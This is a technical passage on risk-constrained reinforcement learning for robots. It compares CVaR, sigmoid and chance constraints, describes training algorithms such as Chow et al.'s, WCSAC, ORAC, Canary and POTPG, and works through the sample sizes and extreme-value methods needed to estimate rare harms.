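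Majumdar and Pavone also warn against getting risk sensitivity by reshaping the cost function, which they say can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. The warning fits a carelessly chosen sigmoid. But an objection to all test functions would also count against expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk in economics, which likewise averages a nonlinear function of outcomes.

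The sigmoid is incoherent partly because of how it is expressed. An expected sigmoid of 0.269 is not an amount of money, so nobody could use it as a deposit. Cao and Zavala instead define their SigVaR measure in cost units, as the smallest amount that must be subtracted from the cost for the expected test function to meet the limit. If the plain sigmoid is treated the same way, with a width of 5 and a risk budget of 0.05, Policy 1's cost would have to fall by 9.7 in every episode, while Policy 3's could rise by 9.2. In this form the measure satisfies the monotonicity and translation axioms, but it still fails subadditivity and, because the width is fixed, scaling.

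Subadditivity is the axiom that separates CVaR from value at risk, and its justification depends most on treating risk as a deposit set aside to cover costs. A shared fund for two robots can be smaller than two separate funds because both robots will rarely need it at once. This reasoning doesn't carry over to injuries, since a person injured by one robot isn't helped when the other causes no harm. Majumdar and Pavone concede a different limitation. In low-level control, one cost might penalise a humanoid robot for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't perform these tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. They leave open whether subadditivity and the axiom about costs that rise together should apply there.

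Subadditivity also has the practical use of letting designers divide a limit among teams. Exceedance limits permit a division too, as long as the tolerances are divided along with the budgets. If the total cost exceeds $d_1 + d_2$, at least one part has exceeded its own budget, and therefore

$$P(C_1 + C_2 > d_1 + d_2) \le P(C_1 > d_1) + P(C_2 > d_2) .$$

In the earlier example, two independent hazards each struck in 4% of episodes. The inequality gives an upper bound of 8% on the share of episodes in which at least one strikes, and the true share is 7.84%.

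Tangri and Calliess acknowledge CVaR's theoretical and computational advantages, but consider value at risk "a more intuitive and direct representation of risk" where there are absolute failure states. In one of their test tasks, a walking robot has a limited battery, and the episode ends if the battery runs out.

The two constraints can rank policies in opposite orders, as invented numbers for such a robot show. The cost is the energy used in an episode, and the robot's capacity is 100. A careful policy uses 99 in every episode and never runs out. A careless policy uses 20 in 95% of episodes and all 100 in the other 5%, which strands the robot. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the careful policy has a CVaR of 99 and the careless one a CVaR of 60, so any CVaR limit at that tail fraction that excludes the careless policy also excludes the careful one. An exceedance limit on running out, with any tolerance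 below 5%, excludes only the careless policy.

A defender of CVaR can answer that the designer chose the wrong cost. If the cost were 1 for a flat battery and 0 otherwise, the careless policy would have a CVaR of 0.5 and the careful one a CVaR of 0. That answer works, but CVaR then equals the failure probability divided by $\alpha$, as long as that probability is at most $\alpha$. A limit of 0.2 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would be an indirect way of limiting failures to 2% of episodes.

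## How is an agent trained under each constraint?

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the quantity of interest is a sum over steps. The value of a state, the expected total from that state onwards, then equals the expected amount at the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end.

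The mean constraint fits this pattern because the episode cost is the sum of the step costs, but an expected sigmoid doesn't. For example, suppose the sigmoid has width 5 and is centred on the budget of 25, and an episode has two steps that cost 15 each. The sigmoid is 0.119 at a cost of 15, so applying it to each step and adding the results gives 0.238. Applying it to the episode's total cost of 30 gives 0.731.

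No fixed penalty for a cost of 15 can correct this. A second step with a cost of 15 raises the sigmoid from 0.007 to 0.119 if the first step had zero cost, but from 0.119 to 0.731 if the first step also had a cost of 15. The right penalty therefore depends on the cost so far, which the ordinary state doesn't record.

### Carrying the running cost

State augmentation adds the missing number to the state. The agent starts each episode with a running cost $z = 0$ and adds each step's cost $c$ to it. It pays nothing during the episode and $h(z)$ at the end. Let $U(s,z)$ be the expected final charge from state $s$ with running cost $z$. Then

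$$U(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s',\, z + c)\bigr], \qquad U(\text{end}, z) = h(z),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is an ordinary Bellman equation in which every charge except the last is zero.

Suppose a robot's first step costs 0 or 20 with equal probability, and both outcomes leave it in the same place. The robot then chooses between a slow move, which costs nothing, and a fast move, which costs 10 and earns a reward of 1.

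| Cost of first step | Final charge if slow | Final charge if fast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |

If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 5, the fast move adds a penalty of about 0.2 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so its reward outweighs the penalty only after a first step with no cost. Working backwards gives an expected charge at the start of $0.5 \times 0.047 + 0.5 \times 0.269 = 0.158$.

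A robot that can't observe $z$ has to behave the same way in both cases. Under a risk budget of 0.2, it could move fast in about 25% of episodes. A robot that observes $z$ could move fast in about 59%, by always doing so after a cost-free first step and occasionally after a costly one.

Chow and colleagues use the same idea but count downwards. For a chance constraint, the counter starts at the budget, and the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda$ at the end if nothing is left. For CVaR, the counter starts at the trial threshold $\nu$ from the minimisation formula, and the penalty is $\lambda/\alpha$ for each unit of cost above $\nu$. They cite earlier results showing that the best policy under a CVaR constraint needs only the time step, the current state and the accumulated cost.

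Sauté RL, a method that Aivar Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, also keeps the remaining budget in the state, but it is designed to keep every episode within budget. The agent receives its normal reward while some budget remains. Once it exceeds the budget, it receives a large fixed penalty at each step instead. Because the penalty starts as soon as the budget runs out, it is easier to learn from than a penalty at the end of the episode. But the penalty is the same whether the agent exceeds the budget by 1 or by 1,000, so the agent then has no incentive to limit further harm.

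### The two policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that improves the objective. Both constraints require the gradient of an expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(C)]$, which is a sum over possible episodes $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(C)] = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, f(C(\tau)) .$$

Only the probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ depends on $\theta$, and its gradient is $P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities, which do not depend on $\theta$, and the policy's action probabilities, which do. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient:

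$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(C)] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(C) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z_t)\Bigr] .$$

The sum on the right is the episode's score, the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. To reduce the expected charge, the algorithm moves the parameters opposite to each episode's score, in proportion to $f(C)$. The formula doesn't use the derivative of $f$, so it works even when $f$ is an indicator.

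For the expected-test-function constraint, the weight is $f(C) = h(C)$. For CVaR it is

$$f(C) = \frac{(C-\nu)^+}{\alpha} .$$

The best $\nu$ also shifts when the policy changes, but at the minimum a small shift in $\nu$ has no first-order effect on CVaR, so the gradient has no extra term. The table compares the weights for a sigmoid of width 5 and for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ when $\nu$ is 20.

| Episode cost | Sigmoid weight | CVaR weight |
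|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.550 | 60 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 9,800 |

The sigmoid penalizes episodes with costs of 100 and 1,000 equally, but CVaR penalizes the 1,000-cost episode about twelve times as heavily as the 100-cost one, so a single extreme episode can dominate an update.

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues combine two kinds of weighting in one formula. They collect complete episodes, sort them by total reward, and multiply each episode's score by a utility of that total and by a weight based on the episode's rank in the batch. They constrain mean cost, but designers could apply the same weights to cost. A test function would then replace the utility, and the rank weights would be equal. CVaR corresponds to rank weights that are zero outside the worst fraction $\alpha$, although its exact gradient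 also subtracts $\nu$ from each cost in the tail.

### Learning the threshold and the multiplier

CVaR training has to find the policy, the threshold $\nu$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ at the same time. Each iteration of the basic algorithm of Chow and colleagues, rewritten here with $\alpha$ as the tail fraction, has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes and record their costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$.
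2. Move the threshold towards the value at risk, with step size $\eta_\nu$:
$$\nu \leftarrow \nu - \eta_\nu\, \lambda \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{C_i \ge \nu\}\Bigr).$$
3. Adjust the policy to increase $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]/\alpha$, using the gradient above.
4. Adjust the multiplier by the estimated violation, with step size $\eta_\lambda$:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_\lambda \Bigl(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i (C_i - \nu)^+ - d\Bigr).$$

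The algorithm also keeps all three quantities within fixed ranges, so $\lambda$ never falls below zero.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$, $\nu = 20$ and 15 of 100 episodes have costs above 20, exceeding it by 10 on average. The bracket in step 2 is $1 - 0.15/0.1 = -0.5$, so the threshold rises. In step 4 the estimated CVaR is $20 + 0.15 \times 10/0.1 = 35$. This exceeds the budget by 10, so the multiplier rises by 10 times its step size.

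The threshold is updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, and the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one goes to zero as training continues. The threshold is therefore effectively settled at each policy update, and the multiplier is nearly constant. Chow and colleagues use this separation to prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall, provided that episodes have a bounded length and some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin.

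The rule in step 2 contains the multiplier $\lambda$ as a factor, so the threshold stops moving whenever $\lambda$ is zero. The danger is limited because any threshold gives an upper bound on CVaR. A stale threshold therefore overstates the violation on average, which eventually makes $\lambda$ positive again.

A constraint on an expected test function needs no threshold search, so the algorithm skips step 2. The policy's penalty becomes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(C)]$, and the multiplier changes in proportion to the average of $h(C_i)$ minus $\varepsilon$. Chow and colleagues give this simpler, two-speed algorithm for the chance constraint, where $h$ is an indicator.

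Updates based on complete episodes are noisy, especially when episodes are long. In a purchasing problem with at most 20 steps and a 5% tail, Chow and colleagues set $N$ to 500,000. Their actor-critic versions reduce the noise by training a critic, a function that predicts the expected total from each augmented state, so the policy can learn after every step. The critic also helps set the threshold $\nu$. Since the counter starts at $\nu$, comparing the critic's predictions for slightly higher and lower starting values shows how the expected charge changes with $\nu$.

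### Planning at the start and re-planning midway

The fixed threshold also settles when CVaR is computed. This matters because CVaR computed at the start of an episode and CVaR recomputed halfway through can favour different actions, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose a robot breaks down immediately in 10% of episodes, at a cost of 25. In the other 90% it reaches a corridor, where it can take a fast route that costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, or a slow route that always costs nothing. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the breakdowns make up the worst tenth of all episodes, so CVaR at the start is 25 whichever route the robot plans to take. But once the robot is in the corridor, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 20 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one. With a multiplier of 1 and a reward of 10 for taking the fast route, the robot would plan at the start to take it,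 then switch to the slow route on reaching the corridor.

Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. A robot that carries $\nu$ and the running cost avoids it. If its plan includes the fast route, $\nu$ is 20, and a cost of 20 incurs no charge either at the start or in the corridor. With an expected test function and a fixed multiplier, the conflict never arises, because the Bellman equation holds for the same final charge throughout. (Reimposing the limit itself midway can still change the plan, as it can even for a mean constraint.)

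Keeping to the original plan is not clearly better than recomputing. Under that plan, a cost of 20 in the corridor counts as harmless only because costs are higher in episodes that never reach the corridor. People standing in the corridor might prefer the robot to recompute. But the designer set the limit for whole episodes, and the fixed threshold enforces it.

In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) instead call a policy safe only if the CVaR of the remaining cost is within budget at every step. This can rule out a policy that is within budget at the start. Suppose half of all episodes have zero cost, while the other half lead to a junction where the robot faces a 5% chance of a cost of 60. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 15 over all episodes but 30 at the junction.

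### Distributional critics

Yang and colleagues introduced worst-case soft actor critic (WCSAC) in 2021, and later work often uses it as a baseline. It builds on an algorithm that reuses stored experience, so it needs fewer new episodes than the method of Chow and colleagues. Its critic predicts the whole distribution of the remaining cost, not just the mean as an ordinary critic does, and WCSAC computes CVaR from that distribution.

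The first version assumes that the remaining cost has a normal distribution. The critic then has to learn only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor in front of $\sigma$ is about 1.75. For Policy 2, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives about 63, while the true CVaR is 100. For Policy 3 at $\alpha = 0.01$ it gives about 275 instead of 1,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may underestimate the cost.

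Their second version makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. A neural network receives a position $u$ between 0 and 1 and predicts the cost at that position when outcomes are sorted from lowest to highest cost. Its training target is the cost of the current step plus a discounted prediction for the next state. The loss multiplies the error by $u$ if the target is above the prediction, and by $1-u$ otherwise. At $u = 0.9$, underestimates therefore count nine times as much as overestimates, and the prediction settles where about a tenth of targets lie above it. Averaging the predictions for $u$ between 0.9 and 1 gives CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

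The resulting CVaR is for one state and one action, and training averages it over many states. Kim and colleagues point out that this average is lower than the CVaR of the whole episode, and suggest this is why WCSAC exceeded its limits in their tests. Mixing two starting states can raise CVaR in the same way as tossing a coin to choose between two policies.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) partly corrects for this. The method still trains the policy on the critic's estimate for each state, but adjusts the multiplier using the measured CVaR of recent complete episodes. If the critic underestimates the tail, recorded costs stay too high and the multiplier keeps rising until the policy becomes safer. The method is named after Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to training updates. It uses this noise for the reward critics, but the noise destabilised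 the cost critic.

Keswani and colleagues also show that if the critic's predictions have a root mean squared error of $\delta$ over all positions $u$, the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. In the worst case, all the squared error lies in the tail, where it averages $\delta^2/\alpha$. With $\delta = 2$, the error in CVaR can reach 6.3 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.01$, so a critic that predicts ordinary costs well can be badly wrong about costs in the tail. Neither this method nor WCSAC adds the running cost to the state, so an agent trained with either one cannot act more cautiously as its budget runs down.

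Constraining the tail of the cost distribution can also stop an agent from exploring enough. McCarthy and colleagues tested WCSAC in a maze with a cost limit of 5 and a tail fraction of 0.05. A short route usually cost 2, but it cost 20 if a hidden guard was present, while a long route always cost 4. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the worst 5% of outcomes on the short route all cost 20, so the agent should have learned to take the long route. WCSAC failed to do so in seven of ten training runs, and in the run they illustrate the agent took neither route. They attribute the failure to an overestimate of the long route's cost, which the agent never corrected because it did not try the route often enough.

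McCarthy and colleagues' remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), trains several cost critics from different starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. During exploration, the agent adds a bonus for disagreement to its reward estimates and subtracts a bonus for disagreement from its cost estimates, so it tries routes it knows little about. The policy intended for deployment still learns from the ordinary CVaR penalty. They do not claim that the exploration is safe, so the method suits simulators better than robots working among people.

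### Several hinges at once

A designer can use the same method to limit a spectral risk measure, which weights some parts of the tail more than others. Kim and colleagues use the fact that any such measure is the minimum, over increasing convex functions $g$, of $\mathbb{E}[g(C)]$ plus a constant that depends on $g$ but not on the policy. For a fixed $g$, the agent is therefore trained as it would be under a constraint on an expected test function.

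When the weights form a staircase, $g$ is a sum of hinges, possibly with a straight line added. Suppose the designer wants to limit the average of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$. Then

$$g(C) = 5\,(C-\nu_1)^+ + 50\,(C-\nu_2)^+ ,$$

and the constant is $(\nu_1 + \nu_2)/2$. The agent carries its running cost as before and pays $g$ at the end. What remains is to find the two bends.

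Trying every combination of bends is impractical. With 20 candidate positions and $\nu_1 \le \nu_2$, there are 210 pairs, and three such constraints give more than nine million combinations. Kim and colleagues instead train one policy network that receives the bends as an input. At the same time, they learn a probability distribution over bends and shift it towards those whose policies earn the most reward without breaking the limits. For problems with finitely many states, actions and candidate bends, they prove convergence to the best policy overall, whereas Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum. The theorem does not cover robot control, which has continuous states.

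Optimized certainty equivalents, which replace CVaR's hinge with a general penalty $\ell$, need only a small change to the algorithm of Chow and colleagues. The policy's weight becomes $\ell(C-\nu)$, and the derivative that moves the threshold becomes

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell'(C-\nu)\bigr] .$$

With CVaR's penalty, $\ell'$ is $1/\alpha$ above the threshold and 0 below it, which gives back the rule in step 2.

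### A limit on mean and standard deviation

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid both the sigmoid and the search for a threshold. They use the bound described earlier, which limits the exceedance probability through the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost. It is known as Cantelli's inequality and follows from a quadratic test function. For any $t > 0$ and $s > 0$, the ratio $(C-\mu+s)^2/(t+s)^2$ is at least 1 whenever $C$ exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more, and so

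$$P(C - \mu \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{(t+s)^2} .$$

The choice $s = \sigma^2/t$ gives the tightest bound, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting $t = d - \mu$ and requiring the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives $\sigma^2(1-\varepsilon) \le \varepsilon\,(d-\mu)^2$, or

$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\;\sigma \le d .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the factor in front of $\sigma$ is about 4.36. Policy 3 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 99.5, so the left side is about 444, compared with a budget of 25, even though only 1% of its episodes go over budget. The left side is about 141 for Policy 2, 37 for Policy 4 and 20 for Policy 1, so only Policy 1 passes. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy satisfying the condition also satisfies the CVaR constraint at $\alpha = \varepsilon$. A designer who wanted only a chance constraint therefore also gets some control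 over severity, but gives up some reward.

To train under this condition, the agent has to learn the expected square of the episode cost. A square doesn't split into charges that depend only on the current step, but it does split once the agent carries its running cost $z_t$:

$$C^2 = \sum_t \bigl(c_t^2 + 2 z_t c_t\bigr) .$$

The agent receives a charge whenever it incurs a cost, rather than once at the end. If the steps cost 10 and then 20, the charges are 100 and $400 + 2 \times 10 \times 20 = 800$, which add up to the squared total cost, $30^2 = 900$.

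Tangri and Calliess call the algorithm Canary. It restricts each update to policies close to the current one. If none of them is predicted to bring the mean cost within budget, it reduces the mean as far as it can. If the mean can be kept within budget but the full condition can't be met, it moves the policy closer to meeting the condition. It tries to increase reward only when both are predicted to be satisfied. Tangri and Calliess also bound how badly one update can break the condition, but the bound grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee in their experiments, which do not discount costs.

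The main argument given for Canary is that it produces steadier estimates, as measured by the ratio of each estimate's variance to the square of the quantity it estimates. For the indicator, this ratio grows as violations become rarer, and for CVaR it grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. For Canary, it depends on the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode uses some energy, for example, every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance.

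The argument is weaker for rare catastrophes because it assumes that nonzero episode costs do not become more spread out as violations become rarer. Suppose 99% of episodes cost 1 and 1% cost 1,000. Every episode has a nonzero cost, but the catastrophes contribute nearly all of $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$, and the variance ratio for that estimate is about $99/N$, the same as for an indicator of the catastrophe. An agent that hasn't yet had a catastrophe would estimate a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, and so would appear to satisfy the constraint.

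### Training failures and their signs

A steep sigmoid provides almost no training signal when costs are far from the budget. The policy gradient depends on differences between episodes' weights, since adding a constant to every weight has no effect on average. If all the episodes in a batch cost between 60 and 100, a sigmoid of width 5 gives them weights between 0.999 and 1, so the agent learns almost nothing about which episodes were better. The designer can recognize this problem when the average sigmoid stays near 1 while the multiplier keeps rising. Starting with a wider sigmoid helps, since a width of 20 gives the same episodes weights from 0.85 to 0.98. The designer then has to narrow the sigmoid as costs fall, because at that width it is already 0.22 at a cost of zero, which makes it useless as the final constraint.

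CVaR, by contrast, uses only the worst episodes to improve safety. Markowitz and colleagues sort episodes in batches of 30, so the tail contains three episodes at $\alpha = 0.1$ and less than one at $\alpha = 0.01$. Updates then depend heavily on which episodes happened to go badly, and the estimated CVaR and the multiplier change sharply from batch to batch.

CVaR can also stop responding to improvement, because making the worst episodes rarer doesn't change it as long as they still fill the tail. For Policy 2 at $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold settles at 100, so every CVaR weight is zero. The violation raises the multiplier, but the gradient it multiplies is zero. A designer can detect this by checking whether the threshold equals the highest recorded cost. Using a larger $\alpha$ early in training or adding a limit on exceedance probability restores the gradient.

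A single charge at the end of a 1,000-step episode gives the same weight to the action that caused the harm as to the 999 that didn't. One sign of this problem is that the critic predicts almost the same final charge before and after an obviously dangerous action. The designer can instead charge the agent $h(z_{t+1}) - h(z_t)$ at each step, as with the squared cost above. Without discounting, these amounts add up to $h(C) - h(0)$, which differs from the original charge only by a constant. The agent still has to observe $z$, because the same step cost produces different charges at different running costs.

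The return can also collapse when the multiplier grows too large. This is inevitable if no policy satisfies the constraint, which happens when the sigmoid is too wide for its risk budget. The multiplier then rises at every update until the cost penalty outweighs any reward. Chow and colleagues' algorithm would make this worse, because it doubles the multiplier's upper limit whenever the multiplier settles at that limit. Evaluating a do-nothing policy before training starts will often reveal the problem.

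The constraints also differ in scale. A policy can exceed the sigmoid limit by at most $1-\varepsilon$, whereas Policy 3 exceeds a CVaR limit of 25 by 975 at $\alpha = 0.01$, so a multiplier step size that works for the sigmoid may be far too large for CVaR. If the return falls and the cost drops far below budget before the multiplier comes down, the step size is probably too large. If the return stays low even after the multiplier has fallen to zero, the penalty on cost is no longer the cause, and the agent may not have found a safe way to earn reward, as in the guarded maze.

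## How many episodes does it take to know that a harm is rare?

The training rules of the previous section all rely on estimates from recorded episodes, and rare harms leave few traces in those records. Suppose the limit is an exceedance probability of 1 in 1,000. If a policy's true rate is at least that high, the chance that $n$ independent episodes all stay within budget is at most $0.999^n$. This falls to 0.05 at

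$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995 ,$$

so about 3,000 episodes without a violation support the claim at 95% confidence. If one violation turns up, the requirement rises to about 4,700 episodes.

Policies that meet the requirement often fail this test. A policy that violates the budget in 1 of every 2,000 episodes on average has half the allowed violation rate, but it gets through 3,000 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a true violation rate of about 1 in 58,000 or lower.

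Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With $t = 0.001$ and a 5% chance of error,

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.5 \text{ million}.$$

Even if none of those 1.5 million episodes went over budget, the inequality would show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 episodes without a violation are enough to show. It needs so many episodes because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including those with the largest possible variance, 1/4. A violation indicator with a rate of 0.001 has a variance of about 0.001. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, needs about 8,000 episodes if the variance is known.

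A training update uses far fewer episodes than any of these figures. With 16 episodes per update, a failure that happens in 1% of episodes is absent from $0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$ of batches. The estimated failure rate is therefore either zero or at least 1/16, which is more than six times too high. With 32 episodes per update, 72% of batches still contain no failure.

### Bounded functions and CVaR

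If a test function $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value $m$, the variance of $h(C)$ is at most $m(1-m)$, whatever the distribution of costs. A sigmoid is such a function, so the designer can apply Hoeffding's inequality to its expected value without knowing how large costs can get.

Empirical CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average cost of the worst 10% of sampled episodes. For Policy 3, which has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and 0 otherwise, the true value is 100. Of samples of 100 episodes, 37% contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of 0, 37% contain exactly one and give the correct value, and 26% contain two or more and give an estimate of at least 200.

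The expected sigmoid is no more accurate on this policy. With a width of 1, its true value is 0.01, and its estimate from the same samples is 0, 0.01, or at least 0.02. The two estimates have the same relative errors because both just count catastrophes. The sigmoid has an advantage only when bad episodes differ in cost.

That advantage shows up in the published error bounds. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives bounds for value at risk that hold for any tail, but its bounds for CVaR require that the tail not be heavy. For light-tailed costs, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove that the probability of an error above a small $\epsilon$ is at most

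$$6\exp\left(-\frac{k\,n\,\epsilon^2\alpha^2}{2(\sigma^2 + v^2)}\right),$$

where $v$ is the value at risk, $\sigma$ describes the spread of the costs and $k$ depends on their distribution. The tail fraction enters as a square, so under this bound a move from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 100. Nobody can turn the formula into an actual number of episodes without knowing $k$.

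For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues replace the estimator with a truncated one, which discards very large costs at first and includes larger ones as the sample grows. The designer must know an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[C^p]$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2 to set the cutoff. The exponent on $\alpha$ becomes $p/(p-1)$. At $p = 1.5$ the exponent is 3, so the same reduction in $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% requires 1,000 times as many episodes.

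CVaR does have a distribution-free bound if an episode's cost cannot exceed some maximum $U$. By the earlier area formula, an error of at most $t$ in every exceedance probability changes CVaR by at most $Ut/\alpha$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in all exceedance probabilities at once, and for a given $t$ it requires the same number of episodes as Hoeffding's inequality does for one probability. With $U = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an acceptable error of 5 in CVaR, $t$ is 0.0005 and the bound requires about 6 million episodes.

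### Costs with a heavy tail

Without a maximum, a few enormous costs can dominate the average. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. With a minimum cost of 1,

$$P(C > c) = c^{-a} \quad \text{for } c \ge 1 ,$$

where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if $a > 1$, and the variance is finite only if $a > 2$.

| Tail exponent a | Mean | Variance | CVaR at α = 0.1 | P(C > 25) | Standard error of P(C > 25), 10,000 episodes |
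|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 13.9 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.055 | 0.002 |

At $a = 1.5$, CVaR exists, but the expected squared error of its empirical estimate is infinite for any number of episodes. More than a fifth of the true value of 13.9 comes from episodes that cost over 100, which happen once in 1,000. A sample of 100 episodes contains none of them 90% of the time, so it tends to give too low an estimate. When one appears, it adds at least 10 to the estimate. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes instead of four times as many.

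Confidence intervals don't make the estimate reliable. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) point out in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that the usual large-sample intervals for CVaR assume a finite variance. Guaranteed bounds either require bounded costs or contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

The exceedance probability in the table has a finite standard error in every row, even where the mean is infinite, though the error can be large compared with the probability itself, as in the first row. The estimate is this reliable partly because, like an expected sigmoid, it doesn't measure how large the extreme costs are. A designer who switches from CVaR to a sigmoid because the CVaR estimate is too noisy therefore loses information about the size of the extreme costs, which caused the noise. When injuries differ greatly in severity, the noise in the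 CVaR estimate fairly reflects how little can be learned from the data.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

If extreme costs are too rare to average, one option is to infer them from costs that are high but not extreme. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides a method called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and records the excess $Y = C - u$ for every episode above it. For nearly all distributions in common use, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

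$$P(Y > y) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins. A negative $\xi$ means costs have a maximum, $\xi = 0$ gives the exponential distribution, and a positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail like that of a Pareto with $a = 1/\xi$. The mean is therefore finite for $\xi < 1$ and the variance for $\xi < 1/2$.

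Let $p_u$ be the share of episodes above the threshold, and suppose $\alpha$ is smaller than $p_u$. Solving for the cost that a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

Above that level the excesses again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same shape and a larger scale. Adding their mean gives

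$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1 - \xi} .$$

Suppose 200 of 2,000 episodes have a cost above 20, and a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to their excesses over 20 has $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.4$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, value at risk is about 153 and CVaR is about 258. Estimating CVaR by direct averaging would use only the two worst episodes, while the fit uses all 200.

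The result is very sensitive to the shape, though. With $\xi = 0.3$ the same formula gives about 176, and with $\xi = 0.5$ it gives 400. A difference of 0.1 is roughly one standard error when the analyst fits 200 excesses by maximum likelihood. (The estimate of $\sigma$ tends to err in the opposite direction, which softens the effect somewhat.)

The choice of threshold is also a compromise, because a low threshold biases the estimate if the excesses do not yet follow the generalized Pareto distribution, and a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Troop and colleagues derive a formula for the bias and subtract an estimate of it, so the analyst can use a lower threshold and more of the data.

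No correction helps if the catastrophe has a different cause from the moderately bad episodes. For example, a robot's episodes might usually cost between 0 and 40 because it brushes against things, but once in 10,000 episodes it might fall down a staircase at a cost of 1,000. A curve fitted to the costs of brushing against things contains no information about how often the robot falls or how much a fall costs.

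### Minimising catastrophic losses

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built this estimate into a learning algorithm, which they call POTPG. It minimises the CVaR of cost directly, with no separate reward to trade off against it. At each iteration the algorithm:

1. runs the current policy for $n$ episodes;
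2. tests 20 candidate thresholds, between the 79th and 98th percentiles of cost, and picks a low one at which the generalized Pareto distribution fits acceptably;
3. fits the distribution and computes CVaR from the formula;
4. changes one policy parameter slightly, repeats the estimate with the same threshold and random seed, and uses the difference as that parameter's gradient.

If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm goes back to averaging the worst episodes.

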